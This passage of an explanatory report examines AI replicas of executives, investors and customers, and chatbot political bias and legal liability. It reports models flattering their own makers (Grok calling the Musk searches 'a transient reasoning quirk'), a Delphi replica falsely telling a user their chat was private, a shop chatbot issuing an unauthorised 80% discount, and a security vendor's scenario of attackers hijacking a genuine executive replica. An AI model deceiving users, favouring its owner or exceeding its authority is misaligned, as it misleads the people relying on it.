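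Convovo then repeated 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. The result suggests that Grok's lean came from its searches, but it does not show why Grok searched as it did or which candidates it would have picked had it not refused. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some Grok requests.

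A model can also favour its owner's interests without expressing the owner's political views. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. In one of the most extreme examples, Grok 4.3 was given a blog post about the searches for Musk's views and called them "a transient reasoning quirk" that should not change how anyone used xAI's products.

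### How one person's values at scale differ from a published opinion

Musk and Singer can already reach millions of people with a post or a book, but all their readers see the same text, and critics can answer it in public. A chatbot answers each user privately, and its owner can change the answers for all users overnight. Those answers could affect votes. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those, or about one adult in 30, wanted help deciding how to vote.

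Readers of a published opinion also know whose it is. People who read Musk's posts, for example, know that he owns companies and funds campaigns, and can trust him less on those subjects. A user who gets the answer "Israel" from a chatbot that xAI advertises as "truth-seeking" has no reason to discount it in the same way.

Users may count one opinion twice. Someone who reads Musk's post about a tax cut and then gets the same view from Grok may take Grok's answer as independent confirmation, even if Grok took it from that post. Karl's doctors would have made the same mistake if they had treated his directive and the replica as separate evidence.

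The Convovo and Washington Post results support the view that every chatbot carries someone's values. GPT's lean towards Democrats was at least as strong as Grok's towards Republicans, so it would be unfair to treat Grok as biased and its competitors as neutral. This means the problem is wider than Grok, but it doesn't answer the criticism of Grok.

Drawing on many people's values helps only to a limited extent. Thousands of writers, raters and employees shape a model like GPT, so their individual quirks should average out, as they did when the judgements of Goldberg's clinicians were pooled, but any leaning that most of them share will remain. One person can also still control a model that learned from many people. Grok learned from text by millions of people, and Musk could still promise that it would give a different answer by morning.

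Disclosure works better when it shows where a particular answer came from. Users discovered the Musk searches because Grok displayed them, and they could then discount the answers. The system prompt would not have revealed the searches, because it did not mention Musk. Naming the chatbot after a person is useful too, since anyone who doubts Peter Singer AI can look up what Singer wrote. But the name can mislead when the replica misstates his views, and it means little to a user who has never heard of him.

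Timoneda proposes that developers report, for each release, which users get an answer and how much the answer changes with the user's politics. Until they do, comparing chatbots is an easy check. Grok and GPT named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, so a voter who got recommendations from both would usually learn that at least one was not simply reporting the facts.

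## Executives' replicas at Customers Bank and Circle, and the impersonation risk

If Peter Singer AI misstates one of Singer's views, its readers misunderstand his philosophy. A chief executive's replica can do more damage, because people buy shares and sign contracts based on what chief executives tell them. Two companies used such replicas in 2026 and gave them very different amounts of freedom.

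### A scripted clone on an earnings call

On 24 April 2026, Customers Bancorp, which owns a Pennsylvania bank with $25.9 billion in assets, held its quarterly call to present results and take analysts' questions. For nearly half an hour, an AI-generated voice that sounded like its chief executive, Sam Sidhu, discussed growth in loans and deposits, a bad apartment-development deal and the bank's hopes for AI. Sidhu then told listeners that they had been hearing his "AI clone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026).

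Quartz (2026) describes the clone as an AI-generated voice that delivered scripted remarks, and Sidhu took the analysts' questions himself. The clone therefore apparently copied only how he sounds and did not have to predict what he would think.

Sidhu wanted a live demonstration of the bank's AI work, so the decision to use the clone on the call seems to have been his, but it is unclear whether the board or the bank's lawyers also approved it. Listeners did not know about the clone until he told them. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead the...*, puts the disclosure 30 minutes into the call, while Quartz places it near the end. Analysts mentioned the clone when they asked questions, so they knew about it by then.

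The delay could have misled analysts, because the tone they heard on the call came from software. An analyst could reasonably take hesitation about the apartment deal as a sign of worry, or a steady tone as a sign that the bank had the problem under control. The words themselves might have been exactly the same if Sidhu had read them, since executives often read out remarks that colleagues have drafted.

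The disclosure also raised doubts about the other speakers. Mark McCollom, the chief financial officer, told listeners that his presentation "was me the whole time". The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the following Monday. But the bank released its results at the same time, so the fall is poor evidence of what investors thought of the clone.

Sidhu called the performance a first for public-company earnings calls. That is doubtful, because Burleigh lists earlier cases in which AI versions of the chief executives of the payments company Klarna and the video-call company Zoom helped present quarterly results.

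### An open-ended agent at Circle

Jeremy Allaire's replica writes its own answers. Allaire runs Circle, which issues stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. He used Claude to build an agent that would think and write like him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications, and at first used it to draft text. He was so impressed that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees as the "Jeremy Allaire skill".

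Giving employees direct access to Allaire's agent was a significant change, even if nobody altered the software. When the agent only wrote drafts for him, he could correct errors before anyone else saw them, but now employees could receive answers in his name that he had never read.

Employees know they are talking to software, but it is less clear how they should treat its answers. Allaire says they can use it before they "bring something to me", which suggests it is a way to prepare for a real decision. He also says it is available to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me", which invites them to treat its answers as his.

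Allaire was impressed by the agent but, as with the Dennett model, convincing text is weak evidence that it would decide as he does. Allaire also chose the subjects of his own drafts, whereas employees may ask about problems he has never discussed. The survey replicas did worst on such questions, which were unlike the material they had received. Allaire could test the agent by answering a sample of employees' questions before seeing its replies.

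The footwear maker Salomon also has a replica of its chief executive, Guillaume Meyzenq, which staff can ask about the company's culture, mission and strategy. Futurism reports that the team behind it was still trying to reduce its hallucinations, or made-up answers.

### Rehearsing for a predicted boss

At Uber, employees practise presentations on a replica of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi before giving them to him. "They have Dara AI to tune their prep," he said on a podcast, according to HR Grapevine's *Clone wars*. Khosrowshahi still hears the presentation and makes the decision, so a wrong prediction by the replica might seem to waste only some preparation time.

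But it can also change which plans reach Khosrowshahi. If Dara AI objects to an unusual plan he would have liked and the team drops it, he never hears of the plan and cannot correct the replica. Unusual plans are probably at the greatest risk, because replicas of survey respondents gave less varied answers than the real people did. If Uber then updated Dara AI with records of later meetings, the replica could drift, as Irene's did when it learned from its own refusals.

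Meta may extend this kind of feedback to many more employees. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was building an AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for staff to talk to. Burleigh's account of that report describes a replica trained on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and thoughts about company strategy. An employee criticised by the replica would want to know whether Zuckerberg agreed, but most could not easily ask him.

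A replica can also be unfaithful by design. After budget cuts at Klarna, the marketing chief, David Sandström, set up an AI version of himself that employees could phone to complain, which he called a "venting machine". He made it agreeable and apologetic, saying he "just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore". Callers might feel better afterwards, but Sandström had not made the apologies they heard, so they could not learn from them whether he regretted the cuts.

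Some people refuse to meet a replica in place of the person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double. He told The Straits Times that it did not go well because "they actually want to meet me".

### A false answer about privacy

Delphi sells software that turns a person's writings and recordings into a chatbot. Its chief executive, Dara Ladjevardian, links to his replica in his email signature. An Axios reporter working on *Executives love to clone themselves* asked the replica whether Ladjevardian had access to their chat, and it replied that he did not and that the chat was totally private. Ladjevardian himself told the reporter that he could access the chats and that the replica's answer was probably a "bug".

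This was an error of fact rather than a bad guess about someone's opinions. Ladjevardian knew how his own company's product worked, but a model cannot learn who can open a chat log by imitating how he talks, so the builder has to supply that fact or display it outside the conversation.

The answer mainly put the user at risk, because someone who believed it could have told the replica things they would never have told Ladjevardian. Employees at Circle have good reason to ask the same question before they share a half-formed idea, or a complaint about Allaire, with his replica. The reporter found the error only by talking to the real person afterward, and few of Circle's 1,000 employees can expect to have that conversation with Allaire.

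### Who answers for a replica's words

American securities law is fairly clear about who is responsible for a scripted statement. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is the person or organisation with ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The court compared this to a speaker, who controls the content of a speech even if a speechwriter drafted it. By this test, Sidhu and the bank made the statements on the April call, just as if he had read them aloud.

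One of those statements was that the bank's 500 AI agents and similar tools did the work of 15 employees. Nothing suggests that the figure was wrong, but a company or an individual could be liable for falsely presenting AI as a working product to attract investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). In that case, in May 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the top judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, declined to treat false claims about AI as mere sales talk.

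The law gives companies extra protection for forecasts. If one turns out wrong, the company has a strong defence against investors' lawsuits, provided it warned them that results might differ and referred them to a written account of the risks. The bank's previous call, *CUBI Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (Customers Bancorp, 2026), opened by referring listeners to such documents. A script can easily include this warning, but a replica that talks freely with investors could make a forecast mid-conversation without it.

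Fraud would also be harder to prove against a replica's deployer. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that someone meant to deceive them or was reckless. If Sidhu's script had contained a false profit figure, investors could ask who knew it was false, but if a replica generated the figure, perhaps nobody knew. The case might then depend on whether it was reckless to let a system with a record of inventing facts answer investors' questions.

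Customers misled by a company's chatbot do not usually need to prove that the company intended to deceive them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline later refused the refund.

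Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

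- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers held Air Canada liable despite the linked page, because he saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

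This is a small-claims decision from British Columbia that other courts do not have to follow, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on the terms of its contract with passengers but never producing them. But Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result, holding a medical practice liable for misleading commercial claims that its website's chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

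Both rulings concern false information. When an AI makes a promise, there is also the question of whether the company has to keep it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then have to honour contracts its AI signed, just as it does those its employees sign. That proposal goes further than *Moffatt*, in which Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website and did not consider whether it could make a contract.

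*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot generated a code for an 80% discount, although it had no authority to offer discounts. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind a business even if its agent had no permission to make it, provided that the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the agent had permission. This customer had a weak case because an 80% discount from a help chatbot looks like a mistake and the ordering system had already rejected the code.

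A customer who got the same offer from a chief executive's replica would probably have a stronger case, because chief executives can normally commit their companies. A clear notice that the replica cannot make commitments would weaken that case. The executive's name is the main reason to build such a replica instead of an ordinary chatbot, but it also makes the replica's promises riskier for the company.

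Court rulings about customers do not settle who is responsible inside the company. Suppose a manager at Circle asks the Allaire skill about a contract, gets an encouraging answer and signs. The manager's signature binds Circle, whatever the replica answered. If the contract goes badly, the manager can point to the answer, and Allaire can reply that he offered the tool only for preparation. Bonagiri and colleagues described this liability gap.

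### Fake executives

In the cases so far, the executive or the company chose to use the replica, but a fraudster can also build an imitation without the company's help. The engineering firm Arup lost about US$25 million to such a fraud, which became public in 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, according to TrendAI's *Unconventional Attack Surfaces*.

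The fake colleagues probably mattered as much as the fake officer. An employee who doubts one person on a call can look to the others for reassurance, but here the same fraudsters controlled all of them.

Fraudsters also cloned the voice of Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising company WPP, and tried to persuade the leader of one of its agencies to set up a new business. They wanted money and personal information. Raconteur, which describes the attempt, warns that employees who get used to hearing AI versions of their boss may fall for such frauds more easily.

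A calculation supports the warning. Suppose a fraudster sends a company's staff one message a year in a synthetic copy of the chief executive's voice. If the executive never sends AI voice messages, anyone who notices that the voice is synthetic knows the message is fake. If the executive sends 50 a year, a message in the synthetic voice has only a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being fraudulent. Recognising a synthetic voice would then do little to help staff detect fraud.

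### Taking over a genuine replica

An attacker who took control of a company's own replica could use it to impersonate the person it reproduces, without having to create an imitation. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, expects this to become a serious threat. Its analysis also covers attackers tampering with the material a replica draws on or making an unauthorised copy.

A genuine replica built from an executive's messages is dangerous because it already contains inside knowledge, can answer follow-up questions, and can keep talking to colleagues for weeks. The Arup fraudsters, by contrast, had to research the company and keep up the pretence during a call. Employees have also learned to trust the replica because the company told them to use it.

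A replica's influence may extend well beyond its formal permissions. TrendAI imagines an ordinary program that can approve invoices up to $10,000 and keeps doing so after the finance chief who set it up has left. A replica of that finance chief might persuade a colleague to approve an "emergency" payment of $500,000. A spending limit on the replica would not prevent this, because the colleague would be the one approving the payment.

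TrendAI's analysis is a forecast by a security vendor with a commercial interest in the threat. TrendAI acknowledges that no such takeover had been publicly documented when it wrote. The closest precedent it offers is a 2025 report by Anthropic that North Korean operatives used Claude to pose as employees at large American companies. Those employees were invented, so the case shows that AI can help an impostor get hired, but not that anyone has captured a real person's replica.

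Some of TrendAI's claims also go too far. It calls the loss of a replica permanent because a company cannot make a model unlearn an identity the way it can reset a password. But if the replica retrieves documents, the company could shut off access, restore clean files and start again. The loss would be permanent only if the attacker had kept a copy. TrendAI also expects messages from a captured replica to be indistinguishable from the real person's, though the friends in the private-message test were not so easily fooled. Colleagues who expect to hear from a replica, however, would have no reason to be suspicious when a message sounded slightly wrong.

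A replica can also leak secrets even if no attacker takes control of it. Steve Rafferty, a regional head at Zoom, told Raconteur that he had given his AI companion full access to his work phone and to recordings of his meetings. Such material should make a replica more faithful, but anyone who can question the replica might draw some of it out. Allaire's agent learned from internal communications and is open to the whole company, so an answer could include something he had meant for only a few people. Rafferty points out that a company can set such a tool to share only what is relevant to people at a certain level. That would help protect confidential information, but different employees would then get different versions of the same boss.

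The usual defence against a fake executive is to check an unexpected request through another channel, such as calling the executive back on a known number. This would probably have exposed the Arup fraud. It works less well if the replica also answers the executive's calls and messages, because an employee who checks an email from a replica that an attacker controls might get confirmation from the same replica. The employee needs a channel the replica cannot use, such as a conversation in person.

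## Copies of famous investors that give advice and choose shares

Circle's employees can't easily check whether the advice from Allaire's replica is good. Investment advice should be easier to check, because it can be compared with later prices. Several famous investors have also published their principles in detail. Builders differ widely in how much they let copies of these investors do. Ray Dalio's replica only talks, while the imitations of well-known investors in an open-source program called AI Hedge Fund recommend trades that nobody carries out. A fund launched in 2024 buys shares that language models have chosen using famous investors' ideas.

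### What Dalio's 95% measured

Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. His replica, "Digital Ray", draws on his books, speeches, interviews and written principles. In his launch statement, which appears in Markets Media's *Ray Dalio Launches "Digital Ray"* (2025), he described a text version trained to talk about life and work, then a version that could speak.

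The claim that Digital Ray is 95% like Dalio comes from Dalio himself. In an October 2025 post on X, quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that testers found it "about 95% as good as speaking with the real me" about life and work. The figure was about 80% for investing, the subject Dalio is best known for, and for markets, the economy and politics.

Neither figure measures how closely the replica matches Dalio. He did not say how many people had tested it, what they asked or how they arrived at a percentage. Few of them can have discussed their careers with Dalio himself, so they could judge whether a conversation was helpful or resembled his books, but not whether he would have given the same advice.

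Dalio could run a much better test. He has said he checks the replica's answers by hand against what he would say, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's 'Digital Ray' AI Twin Thinks Like Him*. Like Allaire, he could answer the questions before seeing the replica's replies. If he then published how often the answers matched, outsiders would have some evidence of its accuracy.

### What journalists got from Digital Ray

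A reporter who tried Digital Ray for Fortune (2025) found that it contradicted Dalio on government debt. In one of his best-known warnings, Dalio has repeatedly said that America is heading for a debt-induced "economic heart attack", but his replica answered that politicians would avert a crisis. When the reporter showed it quotes from Dalio, it replied that a crisis was "certainly not inevitable".

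The replica was closer to Dalio on AI companies' shares, and put the chance of a meaningful fall by the end of 2026 at 65% to 75%. But it left out his argument, made on television a week earlier, that investors should not sell just because there is a bubble. Without that argument, a reader of the forecast might well sell.

Anna Krasnova, a journalist at the financial news site Oninvest, got access to Ray Dalio's AI clone in January 2026, when gold had just fallen by $1,000 in a few days. In *Oninvest has been testing Ray Dalio's AI-clone for two weeks*, she describes asking about the fall and getting general remarks about economic cycles. The clone also replied that it did not give personalised financial advice or comment on particular investments.

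Digital Ray gave more specific advice when Krasnova asked for a portfolio to suit a world in which governments print money to cover their debts. It suggested 20% cash, 20% gold, 30% property and other alternative assets, 30% shares and 10% bitcoin, which adds up to 110%. Dalio had written that Digital Ray "doesn't hallucinate". Krasnova could catch this mistake by adding up the numbers, but she had no similarly simple way to check whether Dalio himself would put 10% into bitcoin, which the replica had criticised for having no intrinsic value.

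The switch from refusing advice to giving percentages could also matter legally. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a publisher of general investment commentary does not have to register as an investment adviser, provided the advice is not tailored to individual readers. A paid service that remembered a user's circumstances and suggested a portfolio for them might have to register, even with a disclaimer, whereas publishing a book of Dalio's principles clearly would not require it. Digital Ray was still a test version when Dalio (2026) promoted it again in April, and no regulator is known to have objected to it.

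### A committee of imitation investors

AI Hedge Fund gives each famous investor a separate agent. The copy of its project description on GitLink lists agents for Ben Graham, who looks for shares selling well below their value; Cathie Wood, who backs fast-growing technology companies; and Bill Ackman, who buys large stakes and pushes for change. Other agents analyse company accounts, market mood and risk. According to GitCode's *ai-hedge-fund*, a portfolio-manager agent then makes the final decision, so the investor agents act as its advisers.

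The project is for education and does not make trades. It is popular, with about 59,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *ai-hedge-fund*. According to PyPI's *AI Hedge Fund*, the developer is also rebuilding it as a permanent fund that users could choose to run live. Its recommendations would then lead to real purchases, but the change would not make the imitations more faithful to the real investors.

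If copies of a dozen investors all run on one language model, they may disagree only where the model portrays the investors differently, which makes their disagreement a weaker safeguard than it appears. Suppose the model misreads a company's accounts and puts its debt at half the true figure. The Graham agent might reject the shares as too expensive while the Wood agent recommends them for their growth, but all the agents would be using the wrong debt figure, and their debate might not reveal the error to the user.

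Twelve imitation investors would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent opinions if their errors were as closely correlated as those within one model family in *SynthAVE*. The number could be higher or lower for choosing shares, and a user could estimate it by recording each agent's forecasts and checking how often the agents were wrong about the same companies.

Past prices are a poor test of such a committee. The training data of a model trained in 2026 includes information about which companies did well in 2023, so an agent asked to predict that year's results may be reproducing them from its training. Telling the agent to ignore later events does not remove this information from the model's weights. A fair test must use prices from after the model's training ended.

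### Why published principles do not settle a trade

Even a fully independent copy of an investor would struggle to work from published principles alone. For example, AI Hedge Fund describes Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's late business partner, as someone who "only buys wonderful businesses at fair prices", but an agent following that principle still has to decide what price is fair.

A common formula for the value of a share is

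value = D / (r − g)

where D is the cash the share will pay next year, r is the yearly return the investor requires and g is the yearly growth of the payments. Take a share that will pay $5, with payments growing at 5% a year. An investor who requires 8% should value it at 5 / 0.03, or about $167. One who requires 9% should value it at 5 / 0.04, or $125. If the share costs $140, the first investor buys it and the second does not, though both believe in wonderful businesses at fair prices.

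The principle also doesn't specify how much to buy, what to sell to pay for it, or when to admit a mistake. Doug Clinton, who runs the fund that chooses real shares this way, calls what is missing "taste". In Quartz's *Why AI still can't replace Warren Buffett*, he describes an investor who looks at 50 companies that all meet the criteria and knows which two to pick.

Records of what investors bought can narrow this down, but they have gaps too. Large American investment managers have to list many of their shareholdings each quarter on Form 13F. The Intelligent Livermore ETF's *Prospectus* (2024) warns that managers can file the form up to 45 days after the quarter ends, that it may show only some of their holdings, and that a model may not identify the reasons for their purchases. For example, an investor might buy one bank's shares only to offset a bet against another bank. A copy based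 on the purchase but not the bet would wrongly represent the investor as liking banks. Irene's replica made the same kind of mistake when it had the fact that she refused prepaid orders but not her reason.

Investing poses a further difficulty that applies less to medicine or philosophy. In *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together*, Dalio points out that beating the market is a zero-sum game, so widely known ideas add little. Other investors have also read Buffett's letters, and their trades have already affected prices. The judgement that anyone can copy from an investor's books is therefore probably the least profitable. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Investment Advisers are Either Going to Be on the Crest* (2026), Dalio advised investors at an October 2026 conference to build "their version" of AI around their own values and thinking, and to challenge its output.

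### How the Livermore fund chose its shares

Clinton's firm, Intelligent Alpha, launched the Intelligent Livermore ETF (ticker LIVR) in September 2024. It is an exchange-traded fund, which investors can buy and sell like a share. The fund was named after the early 20th-century trader Jesse Livermore, but Fortune reported that its strategy drew on the letters, interviews and statements of Buffett, the hedge fund managers Stanley Druckenmiller and David Tepper, and others.

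The prospectus sets out the method:

1. A human analyst sets the rules, collects financial data and lists famous investors, based on how they have done against the market over at least five years.
2. A language model goes through those investors' public statements and filings and identifies four to six major trends, such as a move into European shares.
3. Three language models each build a portfolio of up to 20 to 30 shares from the same data and instructions.
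4. The analyst removes any shares that do not fit the strategy and combines the portfolios, giving each model a third of the total.

The analyst usually repeats this every quarter, and people place the trades. The models were GPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Intelligent Alpha's *Deepwater Managing Partner and AI Investing Expert Launches New Investment Firm* (2024). Using models from three companies is better than running every persona on one model, but perhaps not by much, since Spiro found that older models from these companies made very similar errors.

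This method does not produce a replica of anyone. In a letter from Intelligent Alpha, Clinton called the fund "a sort of mini multi-manager fund". Nobody seems to have measured how many of its shares Buffett or Druckenmiller would have bought. The fund certainly did not trade like Buffett, who is famous for holding shares for decades. In its first nine and a half months its turnover was 264%, meaning it replaced the equivalent of its whole portfolio more than two and a half times.

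It is also unclear how much the analyst decides. Clinton told Fortune that people execute the trades but "it's really the AI investors calling the shots". Under the prospectus, the analyst has the final say on whether a share fits the strategy. Both could be true if the analyst rarely objects, but whether the AI or the analyst makes the decision would matter a great deal to a regulator or a court.

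### What the returns can and cannot prove

The Intelligent Livermore ETF returned 7.52% from its launch to 30 June 2025. Over the same period, its global benchmark returned 11.88% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 11.26%. In September 2025 the fund changed its name to the Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF and its ticker symbol from LIVR to GPT, which is why some websites list LIVR as discontinued.

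The Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF has done better since, returning 11.97% in the second half of 2025. PortfoliosLab put its return for the year to June 2026 at 31.84%, against 27.46% for the S&P 500, and estimated that since launch the fund had earned 0.56% a year more than its exposure to the market would predict. But PortfoliosLab's S&P figures appear to leave out dividends, which add a little over 1% a year, and including them would probably erase that 0.56% lead. The fund is still small, with shares worth about $24.5 million in total in October 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF (GPT) Price, Holdings, & News*.

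Two years of returns cannot show whether the method works. Suppose the fund truly beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but luck moves its result by about 10 points in a typical year. The uncertainty in its average lead after T years is then 10/√T points. A common standard of proof requires the lead to be at least twice the uncertainty, which would take 100 years.

A fund's returns would not show how faithfully its AI agents copy famous investors. A fund could beat the market with shares Buffett would have hated, or trail it in a bad decade with an exact copy of his portfolio. This doesn't seem to trouble Clinton, who told Quartz that he aimed to outperform benchmarks at scale. Investors who chose the fund for the famous names may have expected it to pick shares as those people would.

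There is more evidence on AI-driven funds in general. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Chen, Sialm and Xu of 7,896 American hedge funds. Funds that used AI to predict prices beat other funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, but afterwards their lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the early adopters lost their advantage. This fits Dalio's point that a method stops being profitable once many people use it.

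These funds mostly use machine learning to find patterns in market data and are not replicas of investors. The study's most reassuring finding is that the AI-driven funds did not move together. The average correlation between two funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds using similar strategies. This finding may not apply to replicas, because firms that ask the same few language models what Buffett would buy are more likely to make similar trades than firms that build their own systems from different data.

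### One losing trade, from the investor to the client

A hypothetical investor, Vera, has spent 40 years writing letters that recommend companies with little debt. A fund organised like Clinton's asks a language model for shares that suit her philosophy. The model recommends a shipping company and reports its debt as $200 million, but it misses a note in the accounts showing that the company also guarantees $900 million of loans to its partners. Vera always reads the notes, so she would not have recommended the company.

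The fund's analyst checks that the company is large enough and that the position is within the limit, but does not read the company's accounts. The fund puts 3% of its money into the shares. A year later the partners default and the shares fall by 60%, which costs the fund 1.8% of its value. Irene had invested $50,000 of her savings in the fund, so she loses $900.

Under American law, Vera is almost certainly not liable. She did not advise the fund, take its money or choose the shares, and publishing an investment philosophy does not make her responsible for everyone who follows it. She could be liable if she had accepted a fee to promote the fund and told investors that it picked shares as she would, knowing that it did not.

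It would also be hard to hold the company that supplied the language model liable. Irene has no contract with it, and American courts are generally reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. The fund's manager does have a contract, but suppliers' standard terms usually limit their liability and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Supplying a general-purpose model does not by itself make a company an investment adviser.

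The fund's managers are in a different position because the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an adviser a fiduciary, which means it owes its client care and loyalty. An adviser cannot avoid this duty by letting software choose the shares. The adviser to Clinton's fund, Empowered Funds, hired Intelligent Alpha as sub-adviser to select the shares, and the prospectus names Clinton as the person mainly responsible for daily management. A board of trustees oversees them. In Vera's case, the people in the same jobs would have to explain why nobody read the accounts.

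To hold them liable, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to show that relying on the model's debt figure was careless, or that the fund had misled investors about its checks. The loss on the trade alone would not be enough, since careful advisers lose money too. The SEC does not always have to prove intent, because one of the Act's main anti-fraud provisions also covers negligence.

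Irene's own options are weaker. The adviser's client is legally the fund, not each person who invests in it, and private investors cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act. She could sue over a false statement in the fund's registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive her. If the documents said that an analyst reviewed every portfolio and no analyst did, she might have a case, though the fund would argue that the false statement did not cause her loss. But Clinton's prospectus warns that errors in the models may go uncorrected "for a period of time or at all". If her fund's prospectus had a similar warning and the documents contained no false statement, Irene would probably bear the $900 loss herself.

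### Missing responsibility or missing proof

In this chain, then, the law does make someone responsible for the decision. Bob Elliott, who runs a firm that uses machine learning to imitate hedge fund strategies, told Quartz that investors do not care how a manager decides, as long as the manager is "on the hook for it".

American regulators have already punished one investment firm, AXA Rosenberg, over a faulty model. An error in the computer code had disabled part of the system that controlled risk, and senior staff hid the error from clients after they found out in 2009. In 2011 the firm agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Because staff hid the error, the case was much stronger than Irene's.

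Investigators in the AXA Rosenberg case could also point to a specific mistake in the code. A language model, by contrast, may give a different answer when asked the same question again, and its supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time of a lawsuit. To reconstruct the shipping trade, an investigator would need the exact instructions, the model version, the documents it received, its original answer and a note of what the analyst checked. If the fund kept only the final list of shares, nobody could tell whether the model had missed the guarantees, the analyst had ignored a warning about them, or the data supplier had left them out.

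British law deals with part of this problem in advance through the senior managers regime, which requires a financial firm to give the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager could not avoid blame by saying that the model chose the shares. However, the regulator has to prove that the steps were unreasonable, and there is little precedent on how thoroughly a person must check a language model's work.

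The guidance is less complete for American banks. Regulators have long asked banks to test models before relying on them and to have them challenged by people who did not build them. The regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI. If a bank ran Irene's fund, it would still have general duties to manage risk, but the guidance would not cover how to validate a language model that imitates Vera.

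Responsibility for losses is hardest to assign when there is no fund manager. A user could connect AI Hedge Fund to a brokerage account and lose money on the imitation Munger's recommendation. The developer disclaims liability for losses and states that the software is not for real investment. Munger died in 2023, and the model supplier does not know about the trade. The user chose to rely on the software and would almost certainly bear the loss.

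### A bank that made twins of its customers

Irene chose to invest in a fund that used an imitation investor. In a study from September 2026, a bank used copies of its own customers to sell them things. Researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School reported two experiments at the bank, with about 330,000 customers in total. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes both experiments.

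The bank's existing models helped decide which customers would receive an offer. For some of these customers, the bank used a "digital twin" based on account and spending data to help choose how to present it. The others got the bank's usual messages. Customers in the twin group were 6% more likely to take a credit card, though this result was only marginally significant, and 25% more likely to transfer their salary payments to the bank. These are relative increases, so if 200 in every 10,000 customers would normally have taken the card, 212 would have taken it with the twins.

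The comparison cannot show that the twins caused the increases, because customers in the twin group also received a greater variety of messages. Some may have responded to a fresh message that any marketing team could have written. A third group, with equally varied messages assigned at random, would have separated the two explanations. A fourth, with messages chosen from a few facts such as age and income, would have shown whether the bank needed individual twins. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat it.

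The results do not show that the twins were faithful either. The bank gains even if a twin picks the more persuasive of two messages only slightly more often than chance. Across 330,000 customers, even twins as inaccurate as the replicas in the Funhouse Mirrors study could bring in a lot of business.

More sales also don't show that the customers benefited. A twin of Irene might correctly predict that a message about airline miles would get her to take a credit card, even though she would later regret the interest. This twin would help a seller get around her judgement, which her replica at work was supposed to apply for her employer. To find out whether the offers suited people, the bank would have to track their debts, complaints and cancellations.

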